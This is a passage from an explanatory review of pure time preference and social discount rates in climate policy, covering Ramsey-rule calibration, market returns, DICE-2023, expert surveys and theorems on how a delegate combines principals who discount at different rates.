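Finally, putting the same extra year in front of two futures should not change which of them is better. The weight for a delay of t + s years must then equal the weight for t years multiplied by the weight for s years, so the weights take the form βᵗ, which is discounting at a constant rate. Ranking every endless future this way requires β to be less than 1, so δ must be positive.

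A simple example shows why equal treatment causes trouble. In it, a single generation, the nth, has one unit of welfare and all the others have none. If all generations count equally, this future is equally good whatever n is. Welfare at any given date is zero once n has passed that date, so as n grows, the future looks more and more like one in which nobody has any welfare. A strict version of continuity then implies that these equally good futures are no better than the empty one. But a unit of welfare is better than none, however late it comes. No ranking of these futures can therefore satisfy equal treatment, this version of continuity and the preference for more welfare all at once. Koopmans's conditions were more elaborate, but they led to the same kind of conflict.

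Arrow called this a "crushing answer" to zero time preference. In his illustration, which Chichilnisky and colleagues quote, all goods are perishable and only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up yields a small gain every year forever. Without time preference, these gains add up to an infinite total however small they are, so the first generation should keep giving up more until it has almost nothing left.

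Chichilnisky and colleagues doubt that Koopmans meant his result to apply to different generations. He was trying to define the impatience of a single consumer, and gave that consumer an endless life to avoid the complications of ageing. Diamond has since objected to using the results against equal treatment of generations. Their intentions don't affect the mathematics, and Arrow was entitled to extend it, but whether the conclusion has any moral force depends on the conditions it assumes. Mintz-Woo suggests treating these conditions as ethical principles and testing them against intuition. Continuity does not clearly do better than equal treatment on that test. The economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed in 1980 that a complete ranking can treat all dates equally if it only has to meet a weaker version of continuity.

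The actual future is also probably finite. Chichilnisky and colleagues prove that a planner can consistently maximise expected total welfare, without pure time preference, if the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are limits to how good or bad a life can be. With a constant population and a yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, so the expected number of people is finite. If population grew for ever at 0.2% a year against the same risk, that number would be infinite and the problem would return. Freeman and Groom describe a related solution of Broome's, which avoids ranking endless futures by adding up people's lifetime wellbeing over a limited period.

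Even a planner who accepts all of Koopmans's conditions learns very little about the size of δ. Dasgupta observed that any positive number satisfies them, and Greaves gives the example of 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year. At that rate, a benefit a billion years away would keep practically all its weight. The theorems rule out a δ of exactly zero in an endless world, but they give no reason to prefer 1.5% to 0.1%.

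Suppose there are limits to how good or bad any period can be. If a planner who discounts future welfare prefers one of two futures by a definite margin, then nothing that happens after some date can change that preference. Chichilnisky calls this a dictatorship of the present. With δ at 1.5%, everything after the first 500 years has about 0.06% of the total weight. With δ at 0.1%, it has about 61%.

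### Whether a generation may favour itself

Arrow also made a moral argument for discounting. He quoted the rabbi Hillel, who asked who would be for him if he was not for himself, and what he was if he was not for others. Most people think parents may spend money on their own children even if it would do more good elsewhere. Arrow thought a generation could likewise put its own members first to some extent while still owing something to later ones. Philosophers call such reasons agent-relative because they depend on who is acting.

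Parfit and the economist Tyler Cowen had already distinguished in 1992 between what is valuable and what people have a duty to do, which weakens this argument. A mother who pays for her daughter's piano lessons may think that her daughter's pleasure matters no more than a stranger's, but that morality leaves her some freedom to favour her daughter. Similarly, a government could count all welfare equally and still deny that it has to maximise the total.

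Arrow's defenders can answer that they use the welfare function to decide what the present generation should do, not to measure value from a neutral point of view, and that a generation's legitimate concern for itself belongs in that decision. Kelleher (2017) gives this reading some support in *Pure Time Preference in Intertemporal Welfare Economics*. He argues that the standard philosophical account ties economists to a method they don't have to accept, and that pure time preference might be defensible in some circumstances. Mintz-Woo adds that a positive δ may reflect how demanding a zero rate would be for people alive now. An economist could then agree with Sidgwick about the value of happiness and still use a positive δ.

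But such a number would be a poor measure of how much a policy demands, because that depends on what people have to give up for it. δ discounts a benefit a century away by the same percentage whether people today pay a penny for it or half their income.

A constant δ also favours earlier future generations over later ones. At 1% a year, people living in 2226 have about 37% of the weight of people living in 2126, although both groups are strangers to everyone who makes the decision. Partiality could justify this only if ties between generations weakened steadily with distance, as ties between relatives do. Mogensen (2022), in *The only ethical argument for positive δ?*, defends a view of this kind, which he calls discounting for kinship, against Parfit's objections. He finds several limits to the approach but argues that they largely disappear when a decision concerns the whole global community,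 as climate policy does.

So Arrow's argument may justify some positive δ for a government that acts on behalf of the people now alive, but not for Solow's government, which acts for all generations. Even so, Arrow wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide, for example to about 550 parts per million, was strong enough to hold despite disagreement about δ.

### A hospital now or in 140 years

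Freeman and Groom test both positions with the example of a hospital. Suppose that the economy never grows, that there is no risk and that a hospital would do the same good whenever it opened. A planner with a δ of zero wouldn't mind whether it opened today, in 140 years or in 1,000, but most officials would build it now. With a δ of 0.5%, one hospital today is worth about the same as two in 140 years, but Freeman and Groom think it also seems obvious that the two later hospitals are better. A δ high enough to fit the first intuition therefore conflicts with the second.

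A defender of δ = 0 can accept the indifference. In the example, the two groups of patients are stipulated to be equally large and to differ only in their dates, and there are none of the ordinary reasons for hurry. If the planner allows for a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the later hospital is worth only about 87% as much as the earlier one, so she builds now.

Postponement becomes a more serious problem when money earns a return. Invested at 2% a year, the money for one hospital today would pay for 16 in 140 years. A planner who thought that 16 hospitals did 16 times as much good would wait, and after 140 years she would wait again for the same reason. A δ of 0.5% wouldn't stop her, since she would still value the 16 future hospitals as much as eight today. She would build at once if she recognised that a town with 15 hospitals gains very little from another. Raising μ remedies the saving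 problem in the same way.

Freeman and Groom also report a proposal by Kelleher to keep δ at zero and address fairness to the present in a separate step. A government would first rank its options with all welfare counted equally, then ask whether the top-ranked plan placed an unreasonable burden on people alive now, and reject or change it if so. Faced with the plan to save 97.5% of income, officials could admit that it produced the most welfare and still refuse to impose it. Unlike δ, this check takes account of the size of the sacrifice, and it doesn't require anyone to pretend that later people matter less.

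The weakness of a separate judgement about fairness is that officials can easily skip or bend it, whereas they routinely apply a discount rate to every project. Freeman and Groom think that where governments can't be relied on to make that judgement, a small positive δ may help guard against extreme results, though probably imperfectly.

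## The case for reading patience from markets

A government that counts everyone's welfare equally still has to decide whether to help people in the next century by cutting emissions or by investing the money and leaving them richer. Economists who take the descriptive approach start from this comparison when they match the discount rate to market returns.

Nordhaus (2007) argued that Stern's call for extreme immediate action would not follow from assumptions that fit actual interest rates and saving. In a passage that Kelleher quotes, Nordhaus called the rates that philosophers, economists or the British government find acceptable "irrelevant" to the choice of discount rate.

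### What the money could earn elsewhere

Kelleher gives the example of a climate project that costs $100 today and provides environmental benefits worth $1,000 in a century. If markets pay 6% a year after inflation, the same $100 would grow to about $34,000 by then. A government that only wanted to give people a century from now an extra $1,000 could invest $3 today and leave the other $97 for people alive now. The project also fails when its benefits are discounted at 6%, because the $1,000 has a present value of about $3 and the project costs $100.

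This argument doesn't assume that later people matter less, since someone with a δ of zero should also want them to have $34,000 instead of $1,000. Stern therefore can't answer it by appealing to impartiality, which makes it the best argument on the descriptive side.

Nordhaus also imagined people today making the emission cuts that his model recommends, borrowing enough to compensate themselves for the cost, and leaving later generations to repay the debt. At a market rate of 4%, a cut that costs $5 now would leave a debt of about $250 in a century, so the cut has to prevent at least that much damage. All the recommended cuts pass this test, so everyone who lives more than fifty years from now gains and nobody before then loses. Stern's programme includes cuts that fail the test.

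The argument works only if somebody makes the alternative investment. If the government turns down the climate project and taxpayers spend the $100 on holidays, people in 2126 get neither the $1,000 nor the $34,000. A dedicated fund would have to last a hundred years, and any finance minister in that time could spend the money on something else.

The 6% may also be the wrong figure for society as a whole. The philosopher John Broome, whom Kelleher quotes, pointed out that a market return includes only what investors receive. Most private investment raises emissions, and other people bear the damage. A factory that pays its owners 6% might be worth only 4% to society. To correct for this, an economist has to calculate the present value of damage spread over centuries, which requires the discount rate she hoped to get from the market. Kelleher considers this a decisive reason not to use private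 returns as the social discount rate.

He prefers to count the lost investment as a cost of the project. Suppose the $100 would otherwise have earned 5% for ten years, after which its owners would have spent the $163. At a discount rate of 2%, that lost spending is worth about $134 today, so the project's benefits have to be worth $134 rather than $100. If the investment would also have caused climate damage with a present value of $15, the required benefits fall to $119. This method, called the consumption-equivalent approach, accounts fully for what the money could have earned, but someone still has to justify the 2% discount rate.

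### Savers' choices and economists' opinions

Market rates can also serve as evidence of what people want. Someone who saves at 3% shows that she will give up £100 of spending now for £103 next year, while someone who runs up credit card debt shows that she will pay high interest to spend sooner. Interest rates combine millions of such choices. On this view, an economist who replaces them with a δ of 0.1% is substituting his own opinion about patience for everyone else's.

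Weitzman made this complaint about Stern. In a passage Kelleher quotes, he wrote that economists are supposed to know the difference between their own taste for apples over oranges and other people's. He admitted that society's preferences are hard to infer, but thought a serious attempt to infer them might have reassured the public that Stern's team was not imposing its own values.

Heal, Kaufman and Millner (2023) set out the theory behind this argument in *Discounting the Distant Future* before criticising its use. In an ideal economy, people can trade every good for delivery at any date and in any circumstances. A loaf delivered next year is a different good from one delivered today and has its own price. People trade until prices reflect how much of one good they would give up for another. The interest rate comes from comparing the prices of the same good for delivery at two dates, and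 a government can use it in an appraisal just as it uses the price of cement.

But savings accounts mostly show how impatient people are about their own futures, and Heal and colleagues share the New Zealand Treasury's objection to applying that impatience to other generations. They also cite the philosopher Michael Sandel's warning that if moral questions are kept out of public debate, markets will decide them. An economist who adopts the market rate may keep her own views on patience out of the calculation, but she still makes a moral choice about whose preferences count.

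### Working back from a return to δ

To calibrate δ, an economist rearranges the Ramsey rule. She picks a market return r, forecasts the growth rate g and chooses a value for μ. Whatever part of the return μg doesn't account for becomes δ:

δ = r − μg

Suppose the return is 4% and consumption per person grows at 2%. The value of δ then depends entirely on μ.

| μ | δ that matches a 4% return | Weight on welfare 100 years away | Discount rate if growth falls to 1% |
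|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 14% | 3% |
| 1.5 | 1% | 37% | 2.5% |
| 2 | 0% | 100% | 2% |

A single interest rate therefore can't show whether savers discount later people's welfare heavily or not at all. They might demand 4% because they are impatient, or because they expect to be richer later and have less use for the money.

A descriptivist needs only r, and can ignore how it is divided, as long as growth stays at 2%, since all three rows then give a benefit a century away about 2% of its full weight. If growth falls to 1%, the weights become 5%, 8% and 14%. The division matters even more for health. A government that leaves μg out of its health rate, as the British Treasury does, would discount an extra year of life at 2%, 1% or not at all, depending on the row.

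Outside evidence about μ narrows the range of possible values for δ but doesn't determine it. Freeman and Groom's likely range of μ for Britain, 1 to 1.5, leaves δ anywhere from 1% to 2% in this example. Errors in the other numbers also make δ wrong. If μ is 2 and growth turns out to be 1.5% instead of 2%, δ should have been 1% instead of zero.

More data on asset prices would not necessarily solve the problem. Heal and colleagues point out that when people can't trade every good for every date and circumstance, infinitely many models of their discounting fit the prices they pay. The choice among those models affects the results. *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* reports a regression on published estimates that associates one extra percentage point of δ with a social cost $112 lower per tonne of carbon, or about $31 lower per tonne of carbon dioxide, and an increase of one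 in μ with a social cost $45 lower per tonne of carbon.

### Why safe and risky assets pay different returns

An economist who reads patience from markets must first decide which return to use. Shares have historically paid several percentage points more than safe government debt, and the reason has little to do with patience.

Suppose a boom and a slump are equally likely next year, and an extra pound is worth one and a half times as much in the slump, when people are poorer. A bond pays £100 either way. A share pays £110 in the boom and £90 in the slump, so it also pays £100 on average. If each payment is weighted by what a pound is worth at the time, the bond is worth 125 on average and the share 122.5. Investors will therefore pay about 2% less for the share, which gives them an extra average return of about two percentage points, called a risk premium.

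An asset that paid £90 in the boom and £110 in the slump would score 127.5, and investors would accept a lower return on it than on the bond, as they do when they buy insurance.

The right market rate for a climate policy depends on whether its benefits rise and fall with the economy, like a share, or come mainly from averting a catastrophe, like insurance. Economists measure how an investment's returns move with the economy using a number called beta, which is 1 for an investment as risky as the economy as a whole, 0 for one unrelated to it, and negative for insurance.

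An economist who calibrates δ to share returns without removing the risk premium treats a dislike of risk as impatience. Suppose the safe return is 2%, the risk premium is 5%, μ is 1.5 and growth is 2%. Calibrating to the full 7% share return gives a δ of 4%. Calibrating to the safe return gives a δ of −1%, which would count later people's welfare for more than our own.

### DICE-2023

The 2023 version of Nordhaus's climate model is an example of residual calibration. In the working paper *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon*, Barrage and Nordhaus (2023) lowered δ from 1.5% to 1% and raised μ from 1.45 to 1.5 to bring the model's interest rate down, because market rates had fallen. The average discount rate for 2020 to 2100 dropped from 4.2% to 3.9%. The new rate starts at 4.5% and declines to 3.4% over that period as growth slows.

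The weight given to welfare a century away rose from about 23% to 37% because borrowing had become cheaper, not because anyone had offered a new argument about what people owe to later generations.

Barrage and Nordhaus would not accept that this is a change of moral view. They say their approach makes no case for the existing distribution of incomes, just as a marine biologist doesn't judge the eating habits of whales. The comparison suits their projections of what will happen under current policies better than it suits their recommendations. They also use the model to find the policy that maximises welfare, and they call δ and μ "normative parameters".

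The published article, Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), in *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, treats risk separately. In place of δ it uses

δ − ½μ²σ²t + βπ

The middle term allows for uncertainty about growth. σ is the standard deviation of the forecast for average growth, which they put at one percentage point a year, and t is the number of years ahead. An extra dollar is worth most in futures where growth has been low, and over a long period a small error in the growth rate makes a large difference to how rich people are, so the discount rate falls with time. For benefits a century away, this term lowers the rate by half a percentage point if μ is 1 and by two points if μ is 2.

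The last term, βπ, is the risk premium. π is the premium on investments across the whole economy, 5%, and β is the beta of climate investments, assumed to be 0.5. Their product is 2.5%, which added to a safe rate of 2% gives a near-term discount rate of 4.5%.

The working paper's δ of 1% and μ of 1.5 are inconsistent with the article's safe rate of 2%. At 2% growth, they give a rate of 4% under the Ramsey rule. With the same growth and a μ of 1, δ would have to be zero to give 2%. A descriptive economist who calibrates to safe returns can therefore arrive at Stern's δ without any moral argument, and still discount climate benefits at a high rate by adding a risk premium.

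The effect of that premium depends on how she applies it. Weitzman also considered a case halfway between safe and risky, but he averaged the discount factors instead of the rates. With a safe rate of 2% and a risky rate of 7%, his method gives about 2.7% over a century, so a benefit in 2126 keeps 7% of its value, compared with a little over 1% at a constant 4.5%, the average of the two rates. His method fits a case where half the benefits move with the economy and half are independent of it. The independent half then makes up nearly all the present value after a century. Adding half the premium every year assumes that all the benefits are moderately risky throughout. Market data alone can't show which assumption describes climate damage better, and Barrage and Nordhaus concede that the evidence on the climate beta is thin.

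Their results depend heavily on the discount rate. Under current policies, they put the social cost of a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $66. With a constant discount rate, the figure is $32 at 5%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. Their best policy lets warming reach 2.6°C in 2100, but at a rate of 2%, limiting warming to 2°C passes the cost-benefit test. They also find that different models give similar estimates when they use the same discount rate.

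### What market prices leave out

Taxes make the saver's return lower than the investment's return. Suppose a company earns 6% on a new machine and the state takes a third of that return in tax. The saver gets 4%, so her decision to save reflects how she values a 4% return, but society gains the full 6%. If μ is 1.5 and growth is 2%, the saver's return implies a δ of 1% and the company's implies 3%. Barrage and Nordhaus call the choice of tax rate for long-term discounting a "vexing issue", made harder because some people can't borrow as much as they would like.

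People with more money also have more influence on market prices. Someone who owns no assets has little effect on the return on capital, however much she cares about the next century. *Discounting Nordhaus* makes a related objection from classical growth theory, in which the Ramsey equation describes how capitalists save. On that reading, a planner who calibrates to the return on capital adopts the preferences of the people who own it. A descriptivist who defends market rates as democratic has to explain why wealthier people's preferences should count for more.

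People who are not yet born have no influence on markets. Heal and colleagues accept that someone might defend this on narrow democratic grounds, by arguing that future generations matter only as much as living people care about them, but they think a government should take a wider view of its responsibilities.

Another common defence is that if a policy passes a cost-benefit test at market rates, the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, a condition economists call the Kaldor-Hicks test. Kelleher reports that the American officials who set the social cost of carbon in 2010 relied partly on this test, because the market rate determines how much a sum invested today could pay the victims of climate change later. If warming will cost someone $250 in a century and the rate is 4%, $5 invested now would cover it.

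The test doesn't require anybody to invest the $5. Heal and colleagues find it hard to believe that the people worst affected by climate change in the distant future will ever receive compensation. Kelleher adds two technical problems. Even if the winners' stated gains exceed the losers' stated losses, the winners may still be unable to compensate the losers fully. And sometimes a change and its reversal both pass the test, so following the test could mean going back and forth for ever.

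### Other people's descendants

Even if the government should follow living people's concern for the future, their saving may not show all of that concern. The economists Amartya Sen and Stephen Marglin explained why in the 1960s, and Sen called the problem the isolation paradox.

Imagine two parents who each consider saving £100 for their own child. Each values £100 for her own child as much as £90 for herself, and £100 for the other family's child as much as £30 for herself. If one saves alone, she loses £100 and gains the equivalent of £90, so she doesn't save. If both save, each loses £100 and gains the equivalent of £120. Both would vote for a law requiring them to save, but neither will save on her own. An economist who looked only at their bank accounts would conclude that they didn't care enough about the next generation to give up £100.

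*Cross-Dynastic Intergenerational Altruism* (Nesje 2022) extends this to an endless series of generations. Each family saves for its own children but also cares about other people's. With a very large number of families, concern for other people's children has no effect on how much anyone saves. If parents put a weight of 0.60 on the next generation of their own family and 0.06 on everyone else's, they save 60% of their wealth, but they would save 66% if all the families could make a binding agreement.

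To estimate the effect on δ, Nesje starts from Nordhaus's 1.5%. If people care 10% more about the next generation than their saving suggests, δ falls to 1.2%, and if they care 20% more, it falls to 0.9%. With generations of 30 years, a δ of 1.5% gives the next generation's welfare 64% of the weight of the present one's. Raising that weight by a tenth gives 70%, which corresponds to a δ of 1.2%. The weight on welfare a century away rises by 34% if δ falls to 1.2%, and by 81% if it falls to 0.9%.

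This is a serious objection to the descriptive approach because it accepts the premise that living people's preferences should decide. However, it doesn't justify a discount rate as low as Stern's. With Nordhaus's 2007 values for μ and g, the rate would fall only from 5.5% to 5.2% or 4.9%. The 10% and 20% are also illustrative rather than measured, although Nesje cites surveys and experiments in which people show concern for future generations beyond their own families.

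The result also depends on how much people care about the present members of other families. Suppose each parent in the example minded the other's £100 sacrifice as much as losing £33 herself. The joint plan would then cost her £133 for a gain of £120, and she would vote against it. The paradox arises only if people give children more weight relative to parents in other families than in their own. Nesje considers this likely, since there is strong evidence that people care less about their contemporaries in other families than about those in their own.

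### The Environmental Protection Agency's market rate

The US Environmental Protection Agency used a descriptive method for its social cost of carbon, which was $190 at a 2% discount rate. It fitted a simple model of consumers' preferences to past returns on ten-year Treasury bonds, then extended the model hundreds of years ahead and let the rate change with projected growth.

Heal and colleagues object to the length of that extrapolation. There is no liquid market in safe bonds longer than about fifty years, so nobody knows what investors would pay for a safe dollar in 2226. Experiments suggest that people are more impatient about the near future than the distant future. If so, a model fitted to ten-year bonds will probably overstate the rate at which people would discount later centuries.

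They also accuse the agency of cherry-picking, because it tested its model only on the safe asset. A model that described people's preferences correctly should explain the prices of shares as well as bonds, which models of this kind are known to do badly.

Defenders of the market approach can fairly answer the complaint about extrapolation by pointing out that every method has to make assumptions about centuries for which there are no data. No market evidence supports Stern's δ at any horizon. On the choice of asset, they can reply that safe bonds pay less than shares, so ignoring shares raised the agency's estimate of climate damage. In Barrage and Nordhaus's model, raising a constant discount rate from 2% to 4% cuts the social cost of carbon from $176 to $49. That reply makes it hard to accuse the agency of neglecting the future, but it doesn't justify the model of preferences.

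The agency also had a legal reason for its choice. Opponents challenge American regulations in court, and officials would rather defend a calculation from bond prices than a view about what people owe their great-grandchildren. Heal and colleagues sympathise, but they think the agency should have presented a range of estimates based on different ethical views. They cite a survey of discounting experts in which only 5% thought market data alone were enough to set a long-term rate. A defender of market rates might ask why a panel of economists has more right to choose society's patience than the public does through its savings.

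The objections carry much less weight for a regulation whose effects last twenty years, because investors trade safe bonds over that period and most of the people who gain or lose are alive and can vote. The case for market rates weakens as more of a policy's effects come after the longest bonds mature and fall on people who cannot vote yet. Much of the damage from carbon dioxide will come that late.

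### Different questions about the same rate

Kelleher suspects that many disputes about "the" discount rate are at cross-purposes, because economists use the rate for different tasks. He distinguishes five approaches.

| Approach | Task | Kelleher's view |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Compare a project with a market investment | Rejects it, because private returns omit harm to others |
| Potential compensation | Find policies whose winners could compensate the losers | Rejects it, because the Kaldor-Hicks test is unsound |
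| Revealed ranking | Rank futures by the present generation's preferences | Coherent |
| Value only | Rank futures by how good they are | Coherent |
| All moral considerations | Rank futures by everything that matters morally, including justice | Coherent |

The opportunity cost, potential compensation and revealed ranking approaches are all descriptive, and Nordhaus is hard to place among them. He often writes about opportunity costs, but Kelleher thinks Nordhaus's debt experiment suggests that he may be looking for policies that could leave everyone better off. If so, the spending path that his model ranks highest is secondary. Kelleher cites three other economists who found that this path gives early generations more than they would have under current policies and later ones less, at least into the twenty-third century.

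A payment from a rich country to a poor one shows the difference between the two prescriptive tasks. The payment may be good because it relieves poverty, and it may also be owed because the rich country's emissions did the damage. A ranking by value counts only the relief of poverty, while a ranking by all moral considerations also counts the debt. Kelleher reads Stern as ranking futures by value and Dasgupta as ranking them by all moral considerations. Each may therefore have a suitable δ for his own task, even though the two seem to disagree about it.

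One person could consistently use three discount rates, one for each coherent task. She might calculate from people's saving that those alive today would reject a carbon tax, and also calculate that the future would be better with the tax. Kelleher is quite sympathetic to philosophers who say that present borrowing and spending can't settle a moral question. He thinks a descriptivist's best reply is that she isn't trying to settle one, and he asks economists to say which task they are doing.

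This removes some of the disagreement among economists, but it doesn't help the minister decide whether to introduce the tax. If one ranking supports the tax and another opposes it, both may be correct answers to different questions.

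## Combining people who disagree about patience

A minister who has decided to rank policies by how good they are for everyone still needs a value for δ, and her advisers probably won't agree on one. She could get one by averaging their answers or holding a vote, but some ways of combining opinions lead to plans that the group later abandons or that none of its members wanted.

### What experts recommend

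In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) report emailing a short questionnaire in 2014 to 627 scholars who had published on social discounting in leading economics journals since 2000. Respondents had to imagine advising an international organisation on public projects that affect several generations and to recommend a single long-term value for each part of the discount rate. For δ, 180 of them gave a figure. The mean was 1.1%, the median 0.5% and the most common answer zero.

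The mean is well above the median because a minority gave high figures, up to 8%. The choice between them matters because welfare a century away gets nearly twice as much weight at the median as at the mean. About 38% of respondents recommended 0.1% or less. Drupp and colleagues could not confirm the "broad consensus" for a zero or near-zero δ that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had reported in 2014.

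The same experts also disagreed about the overall discount rate, recommending values from 0% to 10%, with a median of 2%. But when asked for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, more than three-quarters gave a range that included 2%. People who disagree about δ can still accept the same overall rate, because they may also differ about μ and growth, or may not use the Ramsey rule at all.

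Nesje, Freeman and colleagues surveyed philosophers and found a median δ of zero, but the climate policies that followed from the philosophers' answers resembled those of the economists (*Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, 2023).

For the British review of 2026, Freeman and Groom ran an open survey, which they advertised on social media, through professional societies and in emails to university departments. They also sent it to a few invited experts. The median δ was 0.5% among all respondents and 0.1% in the expert subgroup. The survey's introduction gave the Treasury's current figure as 0.5%, and an early question asked whether that figure was still valid. Some respondents with no firm view may have repeated it, so the overall median is weak support for the 0.5% that the review later recommended.

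These surveys of people who study discounting can't show that experts' moral opinions should count for more than other people's, or how to combine opinions that differ.

### Averaging two families' patience

Suppose two families own a wood together and share its benefits equally. One has a δ of 1% and the other a δ of 5%. A manager, who could be a forester or an AI agent, gives their interests equal weight. The obvious method is to average how much the two families value welfare in a given year.

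For welfare t years away, the patient family's weight is e^(−0.01t) and the impatient family's is e^(−0.05t). The group's δ is the rate at which the average of the two weights is falling at that point:

group's δ = (1% × e^(−0.01t) + 5% × e^(−0.05t)) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.05t))

| Years from now | Patient family's weight | Impatient family's weight | Average weight | Group's δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
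| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 3.0% |
| 10 | 90% | 61% | 76% | 2.6% |
| 25 | 78% | 29% | 53% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% | 34% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 37% | 0.7% | 19% | 1.1% |

The group's δ starts halfway between the two families' rates and falls towards the lower one. The impatient family gives almost no weight to welfare a century away, so nearly all of the average weight comes from the patient family. The last column gives the rate for waiting one more year at that point. A constant rate of about 1.7% would produce the same average weight after 100 years.

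The falling rate causes trouble when the families have to act. Suppose they can fell the wood in 2076, which would give each family 100 units of welfare, or in 2096, when the trees would be larger and each family would get 150. The manager compares the two options in 2026 and again in 2076.

| | Felling in 2076 | Felling in 2096 |
|---|---|---|
| Value in 2026 to the patient family | 60.7 | 74.5 |
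| Value in 2026 to the impatient family | 8.2 | 4.5 |
| **Total in 2026** | **68.9** | **79.0** |
| Value in 2076 to the patient family | 100 | 122.8 |
| Value in 2076 to the impatient family | 100 | 55.2 |
| **Total in 2076** | **200** | **178.0** |

In 2026 the manager plans to wait until 2096. In 2076 it repeats the same calculation and decides to fell the trees at once. The patient family has always wanted to wait, and the impatient family has always wanted to fell early. But in 2026 the impatient family hardly cares which date the manager chooses, because 2076 and 2096 are both so remote. By 2076 it cares a great deal. The total starts to favour early felling in about 2059.

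Economists call this time inconsistency, which means preferring one plan now and a different one when the date arrives, although nobody has learned anything new. Even though the manager has followed its instructions exactly, the patient family would have reason to feel cheated if it had borrowed money expecting to sell timber in 2096. A delegate that adds up its principals' welfare in this way should therefore tell them at the start whether it will keep to its first plan or recalculate.

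### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

The manager could try some other method of combining the families' preferences, but Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that a large class of methods runs into the same difficulty. They consider a group that chooses between streams of consumption its members share, such as a public budget spread over many years. Each member discounts at a constant rate, and the rates differ. They then ask for a group ranking that meets three conditions:

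- If every member prefers one stream to another, the group prefers it too. This is called unanimity.
- The ranking of two streams stays the same if both start later, and ignores any period in which they are identical. This is Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency.
- No single member's preferences always decide the ranking.

A smooth ranking that respects unanimity and is time consistent must be the ranking of one member, whom Jackson and Yariv call a dictator.

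The proof builds on work by Koopmans, which implies that a time-consistent group has to discount at a single constant rate. The families might settle on 3%. That would prevent reversals, but it would sometimes make the manager reject a plan that both families want. For example, a new plan for the wood might give each family 10 units of welfare now, take 100 from each in 50 years and give each 175 in 100 years.

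| δ | Gain now | Loss in 50 years | Gain in 100 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (patient family) | 10 | −60.7 | 64.4 | 13.7 |
| 5% (impatient family) | 10 | −8.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| 3% (compromise) | 10 | −22.3 | 8.7 | −3.6 |

The impatient family wants the gain now and barely minds the later loss. The patient family minds the loss but thinks the final gain makes up for it. At the compromise rate of 3%, the loss in 50 years still matters, but the gain in 100 years has shrunk too much to offset it. Jackson and Yariv show that a plan of this kind exists for any compromise rate that isn't some member's own.

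So averaging the families' welfare respects unanimity but leads to reversals. A fixed 3% rate prevents reversals but can go against what both families prefer. Using only one family's rate avoids both problems by ignoring the other family.

The theorem doesn't apply if everyone has the same δ, even if they enjoy different things. There is also no conflict when each option delivers its benefits at a single date, as felling the wood does. At a fixed 3%, the manager would plan from the start to fell in 2076 and keep to that plan. A delegate can therefore use a middle rate fairly safely for simple choices between sooner and later. When costs and benefits fall at several dates, as they do in most climate policy, it should first check whether all its principals would prefer another plan.

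Jackson and Yariv also tested how people choose on behalf of others whose discount rates differ. Participants chose between bundles of blue, red and grey tokens, with each colour standing for a different date. To imitate impatience, the experimenters paid recipients less for later colours, and the reduction varied by recipient. Three-quarters of the participants showed a bias towards the present and fewer than 2% were time consistent. However, participants made only one-off choices and never returned to an earlier plan. Millner and Heal (2016) object in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the experiment therefore can't show whether anyone would have reversed a decision.

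### Letting the weights change

Millner and Heal make a more basic objection: the theorem's definition of time consistency includes an extra assumption, that the group judges the future in the same way whatever the calendar date. Under this assumption, the manager has to give the two families equal weight in 2076 because it did so in 2026. Without it, a group can respect unanimity, take account of everyone and still keep to its plans.

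The method sets the weights once and then reduces each member's weight over time at that member's own δ. In the example, the families start with 50% each in 2026. By 2076 the patient family has 88% and the impatient family has 12%. Waiting until 2096 is then worth 115 on average, against 100 for felling at once, so the manager waits as planned.

Millner and Heal use a story about twins to defend letting the impatient family lose most of its say. The twins inherit a fortune at 60 and divide it equally. One spends freely for ten years while the other saves. A planner who insisted on equal treatment at every date would take some of the saver's money when the twins were 70 and give it to the spender. Most people would find this unjust, since the spender has already enjoyed her share.

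The twins' case also suggests a simpler solution when the principals' money can be divided. The delegate can give each person a separate account and manage it at that person's own rate, so it doesn't need a group δ. This is often possible with a couple's savings, but a stable climate or a sea wall can't be divided.

The argument from the twins also depends on the same people being present throughout. Millner and Heal contrast the twins with a country that finds enough oil to last for generations. The citizens who decide how much to extract in 2076 won't be the ones who decided in 2026, and they have no past enjoyment to take into account. They will probably weigh their own opinions afresh and may overturn the earlier plan. A delegate that serves a changing membership, such as a pension fund or a government department, can expect the same pressure to overturn earlier plans.

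### A compromise between Stern and Nordhaus

Heal and Millner (2014), in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*, apply averaging directly to the climate dispute. They regard δ as a basic ethical judgement on which reasonable people can differ, as they do about the death penalty. In their view, economists should represent the range of opinion instead of arguing for one value. They imagine a planner who divides the world's consumption efficiently between people with different rates, so that impatient people get more of it early and patient people more of it later. The group's rate is then

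group's δ = Σ δᵢ(wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/μ) / Σ (wᵢe^(−δᵢt))^(1/μ)

where δᵢ is the rate of each camp and wᵢ is its share of the population. With two equal camps and μ at 1, this is the formula for the two families. A higher μ slows the fall. With μ at 2, the group takes twice as long to reach any given rate, because the planner is less willing to let consumption become very unequal.

Heal and Millner give equal weight to Stern's 0.1% and Nordhaus's 1.5%. The group's δ starts at 0.8%, and with μ at 2 it falls to about 0.56% after a century. They put this declining δ into the version of Nordhaus's DICE model that the American government used, and tried values of μ from 1 to 3. The social cost of carbon was always between the figures for Stern's and Nordhaus's δ. The compromise makes a practical difference even with μ at 3, because Stern's δ still gives a cost 74% above Nordhaus's.

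One objection is that a small minority can end up setting the rate for the distant future. Suppose a tenth of the population has a δ of zero and everyone else has 2%. With μ at 1, the group's δ starts at 1.8% and falls to 1.1% after a century and below 0.3% after two. Heal and Millner could reply that the majority loses little by its own standards, since it gave the distant future very little weight.

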